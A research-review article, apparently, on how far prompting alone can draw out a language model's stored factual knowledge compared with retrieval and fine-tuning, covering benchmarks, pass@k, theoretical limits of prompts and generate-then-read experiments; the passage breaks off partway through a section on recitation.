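# How much of what a language model knows can prompting alone bring out, compared with retrieval and fine-tuning?

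## Stored knowledge, and three ways to draw on it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. After training, it can answer many factual questions without outside sources. Its parametric knowledge is the information held in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A user can try to get more of that knowledge out by rewording the input. Giving the model documents or training it further can also help, but both take more resources, and both can add information that the model never had. How much rewording alone can bring out matters to anyone building on these models. It also matters for testing them, because a low score on a test of facts may come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from how the questions were worded.

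Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of asking a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If the model names another band, the fact may be missing from its weights, because the training text mentioned it too rarely or the network was too small to keep it. Or the fact may be stored, but this question fails to bring it out. In that case, the model might still complete the relevant Wikipedia sentence correctly when given the text that leads up to it, or even answer the reverse question of where Oasis first played. An ordinary test marks the original answer wrong either way, though more training data would help with a missing fact and a better prompt might be enough for a stored one. Calderon and colleagues therefore classify facts by whether a model has encoded them, meaning that it can reproduce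 them in a context like the one where it learned them, and by how readily it can recall them in answer to an ordinary question.

### How facts get into the weights

Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

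p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. It doesn't explicitly require the model to store facts, but storing them can improve its predictions. For example, a network that had learned only English and the fact that bands play in clubs would have to spread its probability over hundreds of venues to complete "Oasis played their first gig at the". It could put most of that probability on "Boardwalk" only if its weights held information specific to Oasis.

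Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in small networks of about 44 million parameters. They trained the networks on invented biographies, giving each person six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested the networks on wordings not used for that person in training, so memorizing exact sentences would not help. The networks first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their error then stayed for a long time at the lowest level achievable from those frequencies alone, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The networks began to attach attributes to names only after the plateau.

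During the flat stretch, the networks were building the mechanism for recalling facts. Earlier work that Zucchet and colleagues summarise describes this mechanism in three steps. An early attention layer (attention moves information between positions in a text) combines the parts of a name into one representation. The feed-forward layers then act roughly as a lookup table keyed by that representation, and a late attention layer picks out the attribute the sentence needs. When Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained network the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat stretch disappeared. If large models work in a similar way, a fact could be in the table even though a particular question fails to produce the right key.

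*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, although *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. The variety of wordings matters too. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained networks on biographies of invented people, then trained them to answer questions about some of those people and tested them on the rest. Networks trained on one biography per person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Networks trained on the same facts in five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, answered more than 96.6% correctly.

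### Prompting, retrieval and further training

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) called answering questions from a model's weights alone "closed-book question answering". In open-book question answering, the model can also read documents or search results.

Prompting alone here means changing only the input text. The weights stay fixed, the model has no tools, and the input doesn't supply the answer from an outside source. A user can rephrase the question, include a few solved examples on other subjects, or tell the model to think in writing before it answers. The user can also have the model write a background passage and then answer the question with that passage in the input, a method known as generate-then-read. This still counts as prompting alone because the passage comes from the same weights.

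Retrieval gives the model outside text. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, call the usual arrangement retrieve-then-read. It starts with a collection such as Wikipedia, cut into chunks of perhaps 100 words. A retriever finds the chunks that best match the question, often by turning the question and each chunk into separate vectors and comparing them. A model called the reader then answers the question using the retrieved chunks. Many authors call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

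Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and has two main forms. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, in this case questions and their answers. This can teach the model how to answer, or the answers themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two effects by testing the model on people who weren't in the training questions. Teaching new facts this way can also damage what the model already knows. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, training on new individuals quickly corrupted what the network had stored about the old ones.

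Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The model generates several answers to a question, a checker scores each one, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the checker can compare an answer with a known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works only if the model produces a right answer at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

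Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show knowledge or ability that it already has. A prompt that contains the answer instead lets the model read it. If the prompt says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a model that had never come across the band could name the venue. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test with 20 invented facts, none of which had ever been in the model's weights. With each fact stated in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of questions that required applying it or combining it with something else.

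Some prompts fall close to this line. Wikipedia text leading up to a fact comes from outside the model, but if it stops before the answer, the model must still supply the answer from its weights, helped by a strong cue. A multiple-choice question shows the right answer among wrong ones, so it tests whether the model can recognise a fact, which is easier than producing it.

Prompting alone also cannot bring out knowledge that a model never gained in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could test this directly because it used OLMo 2, a family of models whose whole training corpus is public. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 80% to 83% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the corpus and about 44% on questions about events after the models' release. Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed none of these scores by more than about a point. The researchers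 had removed from the second set every question that any of the three models could answer in open form, which lowers the scores on that set and widens the gap. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the solved examples raised scores by 3 to 6 points on facts from the corpus and by 2 to 4 points on the later events. The model could not have read about those events, so the gain on them cannot be recall, and some of the gain on corpus facts probably also comes from practice with the format.

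### The first closed-book tests

The idea of testing a language model as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and looked at which word the model ranked first. The larger version of Google's BERT model filled 32% of the gaps correctly on the main collection of facts, with no fine-tuning. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22%, so not all of that 32% reflects knowledge of the particular person or place. Petroni and colleagues used one hand-written sentence per type of fact, noticed that other wordings sometimes worked better, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the model knew. Later researchers raised BERT's scores by trying a range of wordings and by placing relevant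 passages in the input, two methods that *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes side by side. Only the first tightens the lower bound, because the passages add information from outside the model. Roberts and colleagues used real questions instead of gaps. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models on question-and-answer pairs, with no documents, and the best of them scored 35.2% on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, against 41.5% for the strongest open-book system in their comparison. On WebQuestions, another set of web queries, it scored 42.8% against 42.4%. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that the model BART had trouble both remembering details and using what it remembered to answer. One remedy it suggested was to ask the model explicitly to recall relevant knowledge, which is close to what generate-then-read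 later did.

### Question sets and scoring

A handful of question sets recur throughout this literature.

| Question set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer |
| WebQuestions | Web queries whose answers are entries in the database Freebase |
| TriviaQA | Questions from quiz-league websites |
| PopQA | Template questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure |
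| EntityQuestions | Template questions that each ask for a single fact about a person, place or thing |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short questions, mostly on niche facts, which OpenAI released in 2024 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, with duplicates removed and answers checked |

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) consider Natural Questions and TriviaQA too easy to separate current models. They also found many problems in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They favoured keeping questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. A score on their set therefore measures performance on deliberately hard facts and should not be read as the share of all facts that a model can state.

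The older sets mostly use exact match. A program lowercases the model's answer, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and counts it as correct only if it then matches an accepted answer exactly. This check is easy to run but strict, and it penalises models that phrase things in their own way. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Another 20 answers differed from the key only in phrasing, 20 were correct but missing from the key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source article. Correcting for this raised the model's score on Natural Questions from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. A difference of a few points between two methods under exact match may therefore come from how the answers are phrased.

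SimpleQA uses a second language model to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. For a model that attempts 60 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right, these are 45% and 75%, which give a score of about 56%.

The tester also has to decide how to get an answer from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Yu and colleagues chose it because it gives the same output each time, but it hides the other candidates. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT was asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. It gave Rome and Florence the same reported probability, about 17% each, with Rome listed first. Florence is correct, so a test that checks only the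 top answer counts this as a failure.

### Pass@k and the problem of guessing

The alternative is to sample: let the model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and collect many answers to the same question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way of estimating it. Draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only wrong answers, so

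pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. Take a question with 2 correct answers among 100 samples. Pass@1 is 2%. For k = 10 the fraction reduces to (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 19%. For k = 50 it is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or about 0.25, and pass@50 is about 75%.

Chen and colleagues devised pass@k for computer programs. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The second number is meaningful in practice because automatic tests can pick out the program that works. Someone who asks a factual question usually has no such test and cannot tell which of 100 answers to believe. For facts, pass@k therefore measures what the model can produce, which can be far more than a user gets. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Thinking to Recall*,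 with up to 100 samples per question.

But a model can also reach a right answer by luck. If a model knows only that the answer is one of 50 candidates and picks among them with equal probability, each try succeeds with probability 1/50, so the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, or about 64%. On average this guesser gets 2 answers right in 100, the same count as in the example above. The formula gave 75% there because it was applied to one particular run, but averaged over many runs of the guesser, it gives 64%. So we can't tell from the count alone whether a model faintly remembers the answer or doesn't remember it at all. BERT's answers on Conti are ambiguous in the same way. After Rome and Florence came Naples, Milan and Bologna, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that had recognized only that the name was Italian.

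Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for mathematics in *Beyond Pass@k*. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a model with no special training reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries. They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Suppose one model is right half the time on every question, and another is always right on half the questions. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at τ = 0.8 the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%. However, a strict threshold also excludes facts that a model holds but rarely states, which are the ones researchers studying elicitation want to find.

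A simpler precaution is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. This does not help much with 50 candidates, because a guesser still reaches 48% at k = 32. The number of plausible answers matters more. With 1,000 candidates, a guesser has less than a 10% chance even after 100 tries. Gekhman and colleagues restricted their EntityQuestions sample to four types of fact with many possible answers, which makes their high-k results on that set harder to attribute to luck. Lucky guesses are more of a concern on SimpleQA, where about a third of the questions ask for a date. When a question asks only for a year, a model that can place a person in roughly the right decades has few candidates left to try.

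## Theory: what a prompt can and cannot do to a fixed model

Training text comes from many sources, such as different kinds of writer, and a model predicts better if it can identify the source early. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) base a theory of prompting on this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, which treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor assigns a probability to each source that might have produced the text, updates these probabilities with each token, and predicts the next token by averaging the sources' predictions in proportion to their probabilities. A prompt is evidence about the source, so it changes how much each source counts in the average without changing the model's parameters.

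In symbols, let τ stand for a source and c for the text so far. The prior P(τ) reflects how common the source was in training. Reading c changes it to

P(τ | c) ∝ P(c | τ) × P(τ)

and the probability of the next token x is then

P(x | c) = Σ P(x | c, τ) × P(τ | c), summed over all sources.

Training pushes a network towards this Bayesian rule without anyone programming it in, because any other predictor makes larger errors on average over the training distribution. The network reaches the rule only if it can represent it and training fully converges. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may meet neither condition, though they expect the description to fit better as models improve.

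### How far reweighting can go

Suppose a model has learned about bands from two sources. Source A is casual chat about music. It has a prior of 0.8 and names the right venue for Oasis's first gig with probability 0.1. Source B is local music history, with a prior of 0.2, and it names the right venue with probability 0.9. Asked with no further cue, the model is right with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

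Now the user puts a paragraph about other Manchester bands before the question, and source B is 16 times as likely as source A to produce such a paragraph. The odds of B against A started at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 16 makes them 4 to 1, so B now has a weight of 0.8 and the chance of a right answer is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

A paragraph 100 times more likely under B than under A would raise the chance of a correct answer to about 0.87. No paragraph of this kind can raise it above 0.9, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. If neither source contains the fact and both pick among 50 venues at random, the model is right 2% of the time whatever the weights.

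The ceiling of 0.9 depends on the assumption that the paragraph has no further effect on the answer once the source is settled. A paragraph that mentions the Boardwalk breaks this assumption because the model can read the answer there. A paragraph of related facts might also break it by helping the model find the right entry in its weights.

The same arithmetic applies to generate-then-read. Suppose an exact Bayesian predictor samples a background passage from its own probabilities and then answers the question. Some passages will resemble source B and raise the chance of a right answer, and others will resemble source A and lower it, but over many runs the average is still exactly 0.26. If writing a passage first helps a real model on average, the cause must be something else, such as an instruction that favours source B or extra computation that helps recall.

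### Where only new weights will do

Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can make the ideal predictor as good as one built for the target task if the target is a single source that had some probability in training. A long enough prompt will then concentrate nearly all the weight on that source. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of several sources, or if it requires behaviour unlike any source in training.

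They tested this with coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. They trained a small transformer (the design behind most large language models) and an LSTM, an older type of network, on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. They tried every possible prompt of six flips, and none made either network predict this coin optimally. This is partly because six flips allow only a few different predictions. After k heads in six flips, the ideal predictor expects heads with probability (k + 1)/8, which can be 0.125 or 0.25 but never 0.2.

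These were hard prompts, made of the ordinary tokens the network was trained on. A network turns each token into a vector before processing it, and a soft prompt skips the tokens and supplies trained vectors directly. Six such vectors were enough to predict the 20% coin optimally. The second target was a mixture in which half the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin. Soft prompts helped but fell short of the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weight matrices. The theory predicts that prompting will fail in this case. If the predictor starts from an even spread of biases, its probability distribution over biases has a single peak after any run of flips, but the mixture requires two peaks, at 20% and 80%.

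An ordinary factual question has one right answer, so the limit on mixtures rarely matters. The limit on novelty matters more, since a fact that no training source contained counts as novel. Genewein and colleagues point out that novelty is hard to judge for large models because nobody can write down their training distribution. They also show that an idealised universal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable source, can imitate any of those sources after a suitable prompt. But the prompts in their proof contain longer and longer samples from the target source, so they supply the missing information.

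### Fitting answers the model never learned

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses the network's internals instead of using the Bayesian picture. It studies prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input at every layer and is therefore at least as powerful as a soft prompt. In an attention layer, each position divides its attention among the others. A prefix takes some of that attention and scales down the rest by the same factor. If a word gave two other words 60% and 30% of its attention and the prefix takes half, they now get 30% and 15%. The prefix also adds its own contribution to the layer's output, but it can't make the word attend more to the second word than to the first. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning worked,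 but prefix-tuning did not. Prefixes could, however, bring out skills from the original training and combine them for similar new tasks.

The result on ratios holds for a layer whose other inputs stay the same, such as the first, but in deeper layers the prefix has already altered those inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns in large language models considerably, and more so as they get longer, but still perform badly. It therefore attributes the poor performance to something else, and the sorting experiment is better evidence that a limit on new skills exists than of what causes it.

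Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, found data that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer fit, under some technical conditions on its weights. The data consist of two inputs, each with a target output vector. Each input has two tokens, and only the first token differs between them. Because the last token is the same, it draws the same mix of information from the prompt in both cases. The prompt therefore pushes both outputs in the same direction, though by different amounts, and Wang and colleagues choose the targets so that no single direction works for both. When they tested this, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while fine-tuning the feed-forward layer reduced it almost to zero.

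They did not extend that construction to deeper networks. For those, they show that if no block in any layer amplifies the differences between inputs, no prompt of limited size can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output. Even where that condition holds, the result matters little for facts, because a language model can answer two questions with the same word as long as both output vectors favour that word, even if the vectors differ.

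*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for transformers of any depth, the number of new question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The proof is a counting argument. If the input vectors have limited size, a small change in the prompt can change the output only by a limited amount. All prompts of a given length therefore fall into a finite number of groups, and prompts in the same group produce nearly identical outputs. When there are far more possible lists of answers than groups, most lists cannot be produced by any prompt of that length.

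Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of pairs has an upper limit, however long the prompt, and they present this as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long inputs. The explanation is doubtful for real models because the limit may be far too high for any prompt a user could write to reach. The formula for the limit contains a factor raised to the power of the number of dimensions in each token's vector, which is 768 for the base version of BERT.

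These limits on soft prompts also apply to hard prompts, because a soft prompt can use any vectors, including those of ordinary tokens. The limits restrict how many arbitrary new answers a prompt can put into a model. Bringing out a stored fact is easier, since the prompt only has to lead the network to something already in the weights. The bound on new pairs is therefore more relevant to a model reading retrieved documents than to one recalling what it learned.

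### Hard prompts

Users of a chatbot can write only hard prompts, and there are far fewer of these than soft prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, one token at the start of the input can select at most V different behaviours. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained vector can select any rule that assigns an output token to each input token, and there are V to the power V such rules. With a vocabulary of ten, the token can select at most ten behaviours, while the vector can select ten billion. The gap is smaller in a real network but still present. When Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one vector, they found 46,812 without searching exhaustively.

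Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a good hard prompt exists for a task is NP-complete. A task is a list of questions with answers. A good prompt is a single prompt that makes the answers to the whole list probable enough and is no longer than a fixed polynomial in the length of the answers. NP-completeness means that a proposed prompt is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding in every case whether one exists would also solve a huge class of other hard problems, and nobody has such a method. The proof turns any logic puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It works even when the task is a single question.

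This is a worst-case result about possible transformers, and the proof uses ones built to encode logic puzzles. It doesn't estimate how long a search would take on a trained language model. The definition of success also allows the prompt to contain the answer. For the question about Oasis, the prompt "the answer is the Boardwalk" would probably succeed, and someone who knows the answer could write it without any search. None of these theorems distinguishes prompts that help a model recall an answer from prompts that supply it.

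Yu, Liu and colleagues also prove that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of polynomial length. As the prompt grows, the network's outputs for two different questions become more alike, until it can't give both answers with high probability. The theorem holds only if answers can be of unlimited length. If the answers have a maximum length, the same paper shows how to build a transformer that can produce any set of them with a suitable prompt. Most factual questions have answers of a few words, so in principle incompleteness doesn't prevent prompts from producing them.

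Their results on prompt length also concern long answers. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence as the model writes, because the prompt makes up less and less of the context. For a long enough answer, it hardly changes the average probability per token. A prompt much longer than the answer outweighs the question, so the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. Prompts whose length is within a constant factor of the answer's can avoid both problems on some transformers.

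In a small test, Yu, Liu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Asking for a strict step-by-step proof changed none of the scores. Hints made by compressing the solutions to about a tenth of their length raised the weakest model from 12 problems solved to 42 and the strongest from 59 to 84. Because the hints came from the solutions, these gains are not evidence of elicitation. When each problem came with all 90 hints, the scores fell to 30 and 77. The right hint was still in the prompt, so the drop is evidence that irrelevant text hurts performance.

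Their last theorem concerns prompts chosen by trying them out on sample questions. A prompt that scores well on the sample may have been lucky. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a prompt's success rate on N sample questions and its success rate on all questions of that kind is at most

( √(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)) ) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T. For 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a gap below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 183,000 questions. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt at once, on any transformer. Yu, Liu and colleagues show that in the worst case the required sample really does grow in proportion to the prompt's length. A tester can avoid most of this cost by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. For a single prompt fixed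 in advance, a standard bound gives the same guarantee with fewer than 200 fresh questions.

### Why other theorems find prompts all-powerful

Several papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is one finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes an eight-layer transformer, with an unusual activation function in its first layer, that can approximate continuous functions from short prompts. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem of this type alongside their negative ones. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, number all the functions on the grid, and build a transformer that reads a function's number from the prompt and computes that function.

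These theorems are compatible with the limits because they make different claims. The theorems show that someone could design a transformer that treats its prompt as a program, while the limits show that a given transformer, or every transformer, has tasks that no prompt can make it perform. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a network like the designed ones, and the designs can be extremely impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one published construction would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short pairs. For comparison, the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

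In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that a soft prompt can make a network with one attention layer and random weights, rather than a specially designed one, approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions. Each vector in the prompt stores one example of the function, an input with its output. Hsu and Lai solve a set of equations so that the network attends most to the examples closest to the new input, and its answer is a weighted average of their stored outputs. This result doesn't conflict with the two-input counterexample of Wang and colleagues, in which the inputs share their last token. Hsu and Lai use single-token inputs, so different inputs can attend to different parts of the prompt.

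A random network has learned nothing, so all the knowledge in this construction is in the prompt. In practice, Genewein and colleagues came close to ideal predictions on coin flips by training soft prompts for an untrained transformer. A soft prompt that makes a language model answer correctly is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answers, at least on the questions used to train the prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests training the same kind of prompt on a randomly initialised copy of the network as a control. In its experiments, the prompts on random networks scored well above chance, apparently because they had learned which answer was most common.

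### What a successful or failed search shows

A short hard prompt that doesn't contain the answer has much less room to encode it. If such a prompt gets a model to state an obscure fact reliably, the fact must be in the weights. Failing to find a prompt that works is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because an untried prompt might have worked. The writer Gwern (2020) made this point about GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that in the great majority of apparent failures, a different prompt and different settings eventually worked.

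A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to the good ones, as Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* They trained networks on sequences of flips from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and looked for the prompt that best makes a network predict the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, rather than the more obvious sequence with 70% heads, because each head is 3.5 times as likely under the 70% coin, while each tail is evidence for the 20% coin. Five heads in a row favour the 70% coin by 525 to 1, while ten flips with seven heads favour it by only 339 to 1. Someone who didn't know which coins were in the training data would have no reason to try all heads.

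When Wenliang and colleagues scored prompts on sampled sequences, even exhaustive search often failed to pick the true best prompt, and larger samples did not always help. But the prompts it picked usually performed almost as well. The experiment shows that good prompts can look strange, but it gives less reason to think that a thorough search would miss them. Searches on real language models cover only a tiny part of the space, so they could still miss good prompts.

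A correct answer found by trying many prompts may be a lucky guess, because each prompt gives the model another chance to get it right, just as each extra sample does in pass@k. A prompt that succeeds once should also work on repeated samples and, if it is a general instruction, on questions not used in the search.

A failed search is some evidence that the model doesn't store the fact. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a fact is stored or missing, and uses a search that succeeds on 80% of stored facts and, by luck, on 2% of missing ones. After a failure, the probability that the fact is stored falls from 50% to 17%. If the search finds only 30% of stored facts, the probability falls only to 42%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the search's success rate on stored facts, which a tester can measure only on a model whose knowledge is already known by other means.

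## Benchmark experiments: models that write their own reference text

Finding a good prompt for each question takes a lot of computation. Generate-then-read, in which a model writes a background passage before it answers, avoids this by using the same two prompts every time. If a model with fixed weights scores higher this way than when asked directly, the direct questions probably failed to bring out some of what it knew. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups measured this difference using models such as GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2, and search methods from the same years. Newer systems have long since surpassed their scores, but the comparisons between methods on the same model are still informative.

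### One passage, written and read by the same model

Yu and colleagues tested their version, GenRead, on InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The first prompt was "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question", followed by the question. InstructGPT had no access to Wikipedia, so it wrote the passage from its weights, using greedy decoding. The second prompt contained the passage and the instruction to "answer the following question with just one entity".

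Let q be the question, a an answer and d a passage. A model that first writes a passage and then answers will give answer a with probability

p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) × p(d | q), summed over all passages d.

Each term multiplies the probability of writing the passage by the probability of giving that answer after reading it. There are too many possible passages to add up all the terms, so Yu and colleagues keep only one passage, ideally the most probable, and take the model's best answer given that passage. Greedy decoding only approximates the most probable passage because it doesn't look ahead.

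This shortcut can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model might write either of two passages, and it answers correctly 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. If it writes the first with probability 0.6, summing over both passages gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, while always using the more probable passage gives 0.9. If it writes the first with probability 0.4 instead, the sum gives 0.42 and the shortcut gives 0.1. An ideal Bayesian predictor gains nothing on average from sampling its own passages, but that result doesn't cover using a single greedy passage. It also doesn't cover the effect of instructing the model to write Wikipedia text, which may favour the more reliable sources in the training data.

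The wording of the prompt affected how often the resulting passage contained the right answer. Yu and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to write prompts and tested each one on 200 questions. Among the ten best prompts, the share of passages containing the right answer ranged from 59.5% for "Retrieve a Wikipedia article to address the posed question" to 66% for the prompt used in the main test.

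### Gains with fixed weights

The table below gives InstructGPT's exact-match scores in percent. Where the model had a passage to read, the score is an average over three wordings of the reading prompt. BM25 retrieves passages by matching keywords, while Contriever and DPR compare vectors. DPR was trained on questions from these three datasets.

| Text in view | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
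|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 52.6 or 57.4 | 18.6 |
| Passage by InstructGPT | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Google result | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| DPR passage | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| BM25 passage | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Contriever passage | 18.0 | 51.3 | 16.6 |

Yu and colleagues give two scores for direct answers on TriviaQA, 52.6% in their main table and 57.4% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. It may come from the prompt, since their two best direct prompts differ by a single space before a line break and they report only one of them in the main table.

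The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The final version of the paper still reports an average gain of 6.9 points over the three sets, but the rows of its main table work out to 6.7. With the higher TriviaQA baseline and the averages shown above, the average gain is 4.9 points, and the gain on TriviaQA is only 1.6.

Formatting could explain part of this, but only a small part unless the poor passages from BM25 and Contriever cancelled out its benefit. The reading prompt asks for a single entity, which suits exact-match scoring, while the direct prompt just ends with "The answer is". But the same reading prompts with BM25 or Contriever passages scored below the direct prompt on all three sets.

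The low scores with BM25 and Contriever also show that a bad passage can be worse than none. Google's results worked about as well as InstructGPT's own passages on two of the sets but scored about 4 points lower on WebQuestions. Retrieval was weak in these tests because the model read only one document per question. Outside question answering, the gains varied. When InstructGPT judged whether claims were true, writing a passage first raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 80.4% on one set and from 59.4% to 65.5% on another. In open-ended conversation, writing a passage first made almost no difference.

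Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on smaller open models in *A + B*. Their prompts included solved examples, and they counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. This makes their scores impossible to compare with GenRead's, but it means extra words did not lower the scores of direct answers. The next table shows each model's score when it answered directly and when it read a passage it had written. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one article.

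| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0 → 30.0 | 61.2 → 63.7 | 39.8 → 44.7 | 21.1 → 21.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 19.7 → 26.7 | 50.3 → 51.9 | 38.8 → 36.0 | 18.1 → 21.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.6 → 36.2 | 71.2 → 71.5 | 40.1 → 44.8 | 24.4 → 27.6 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 29.1 → 32.7 | 66.9 → 69.3 | 42.0 → 44.1 | 24.1 → 27.5 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.2 → 31.3 | 59.9 → 67.2 | 41.2 → 45.0 | 24.2 → 29.3 |

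The score rose in 19 of the 20 cases, and the average gain across all 20 was about 3 points. The one loss came from the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Tang and colleagues found that this model often copied answers from the solved examples instead of answering the question. These results make it less likely that GenRead's gain came only from formatting. They also suggest that a gain of 3 to 5 points is more typical than one of 7.

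### Reciting several passages and voting

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, tried to make the background text resemble what the model had seen in training. In their example, a model is asked for the tenth decimal of π. Few texts contain the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but many print the first digits in a row, so the model can find the answer by writing out those digits.

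In recite-and-answer, the prompt contains a few questions, each paired with a real passage that supports its answer. The model then writes a similar passage for the new question and answers with that passage in its context. It does this 20 times with random sampling, and the most common answer becomes the final one. For HotpotQA, the model writes several passages in a row on different topics, so a later passage can use a name that appeared in an earlier one.

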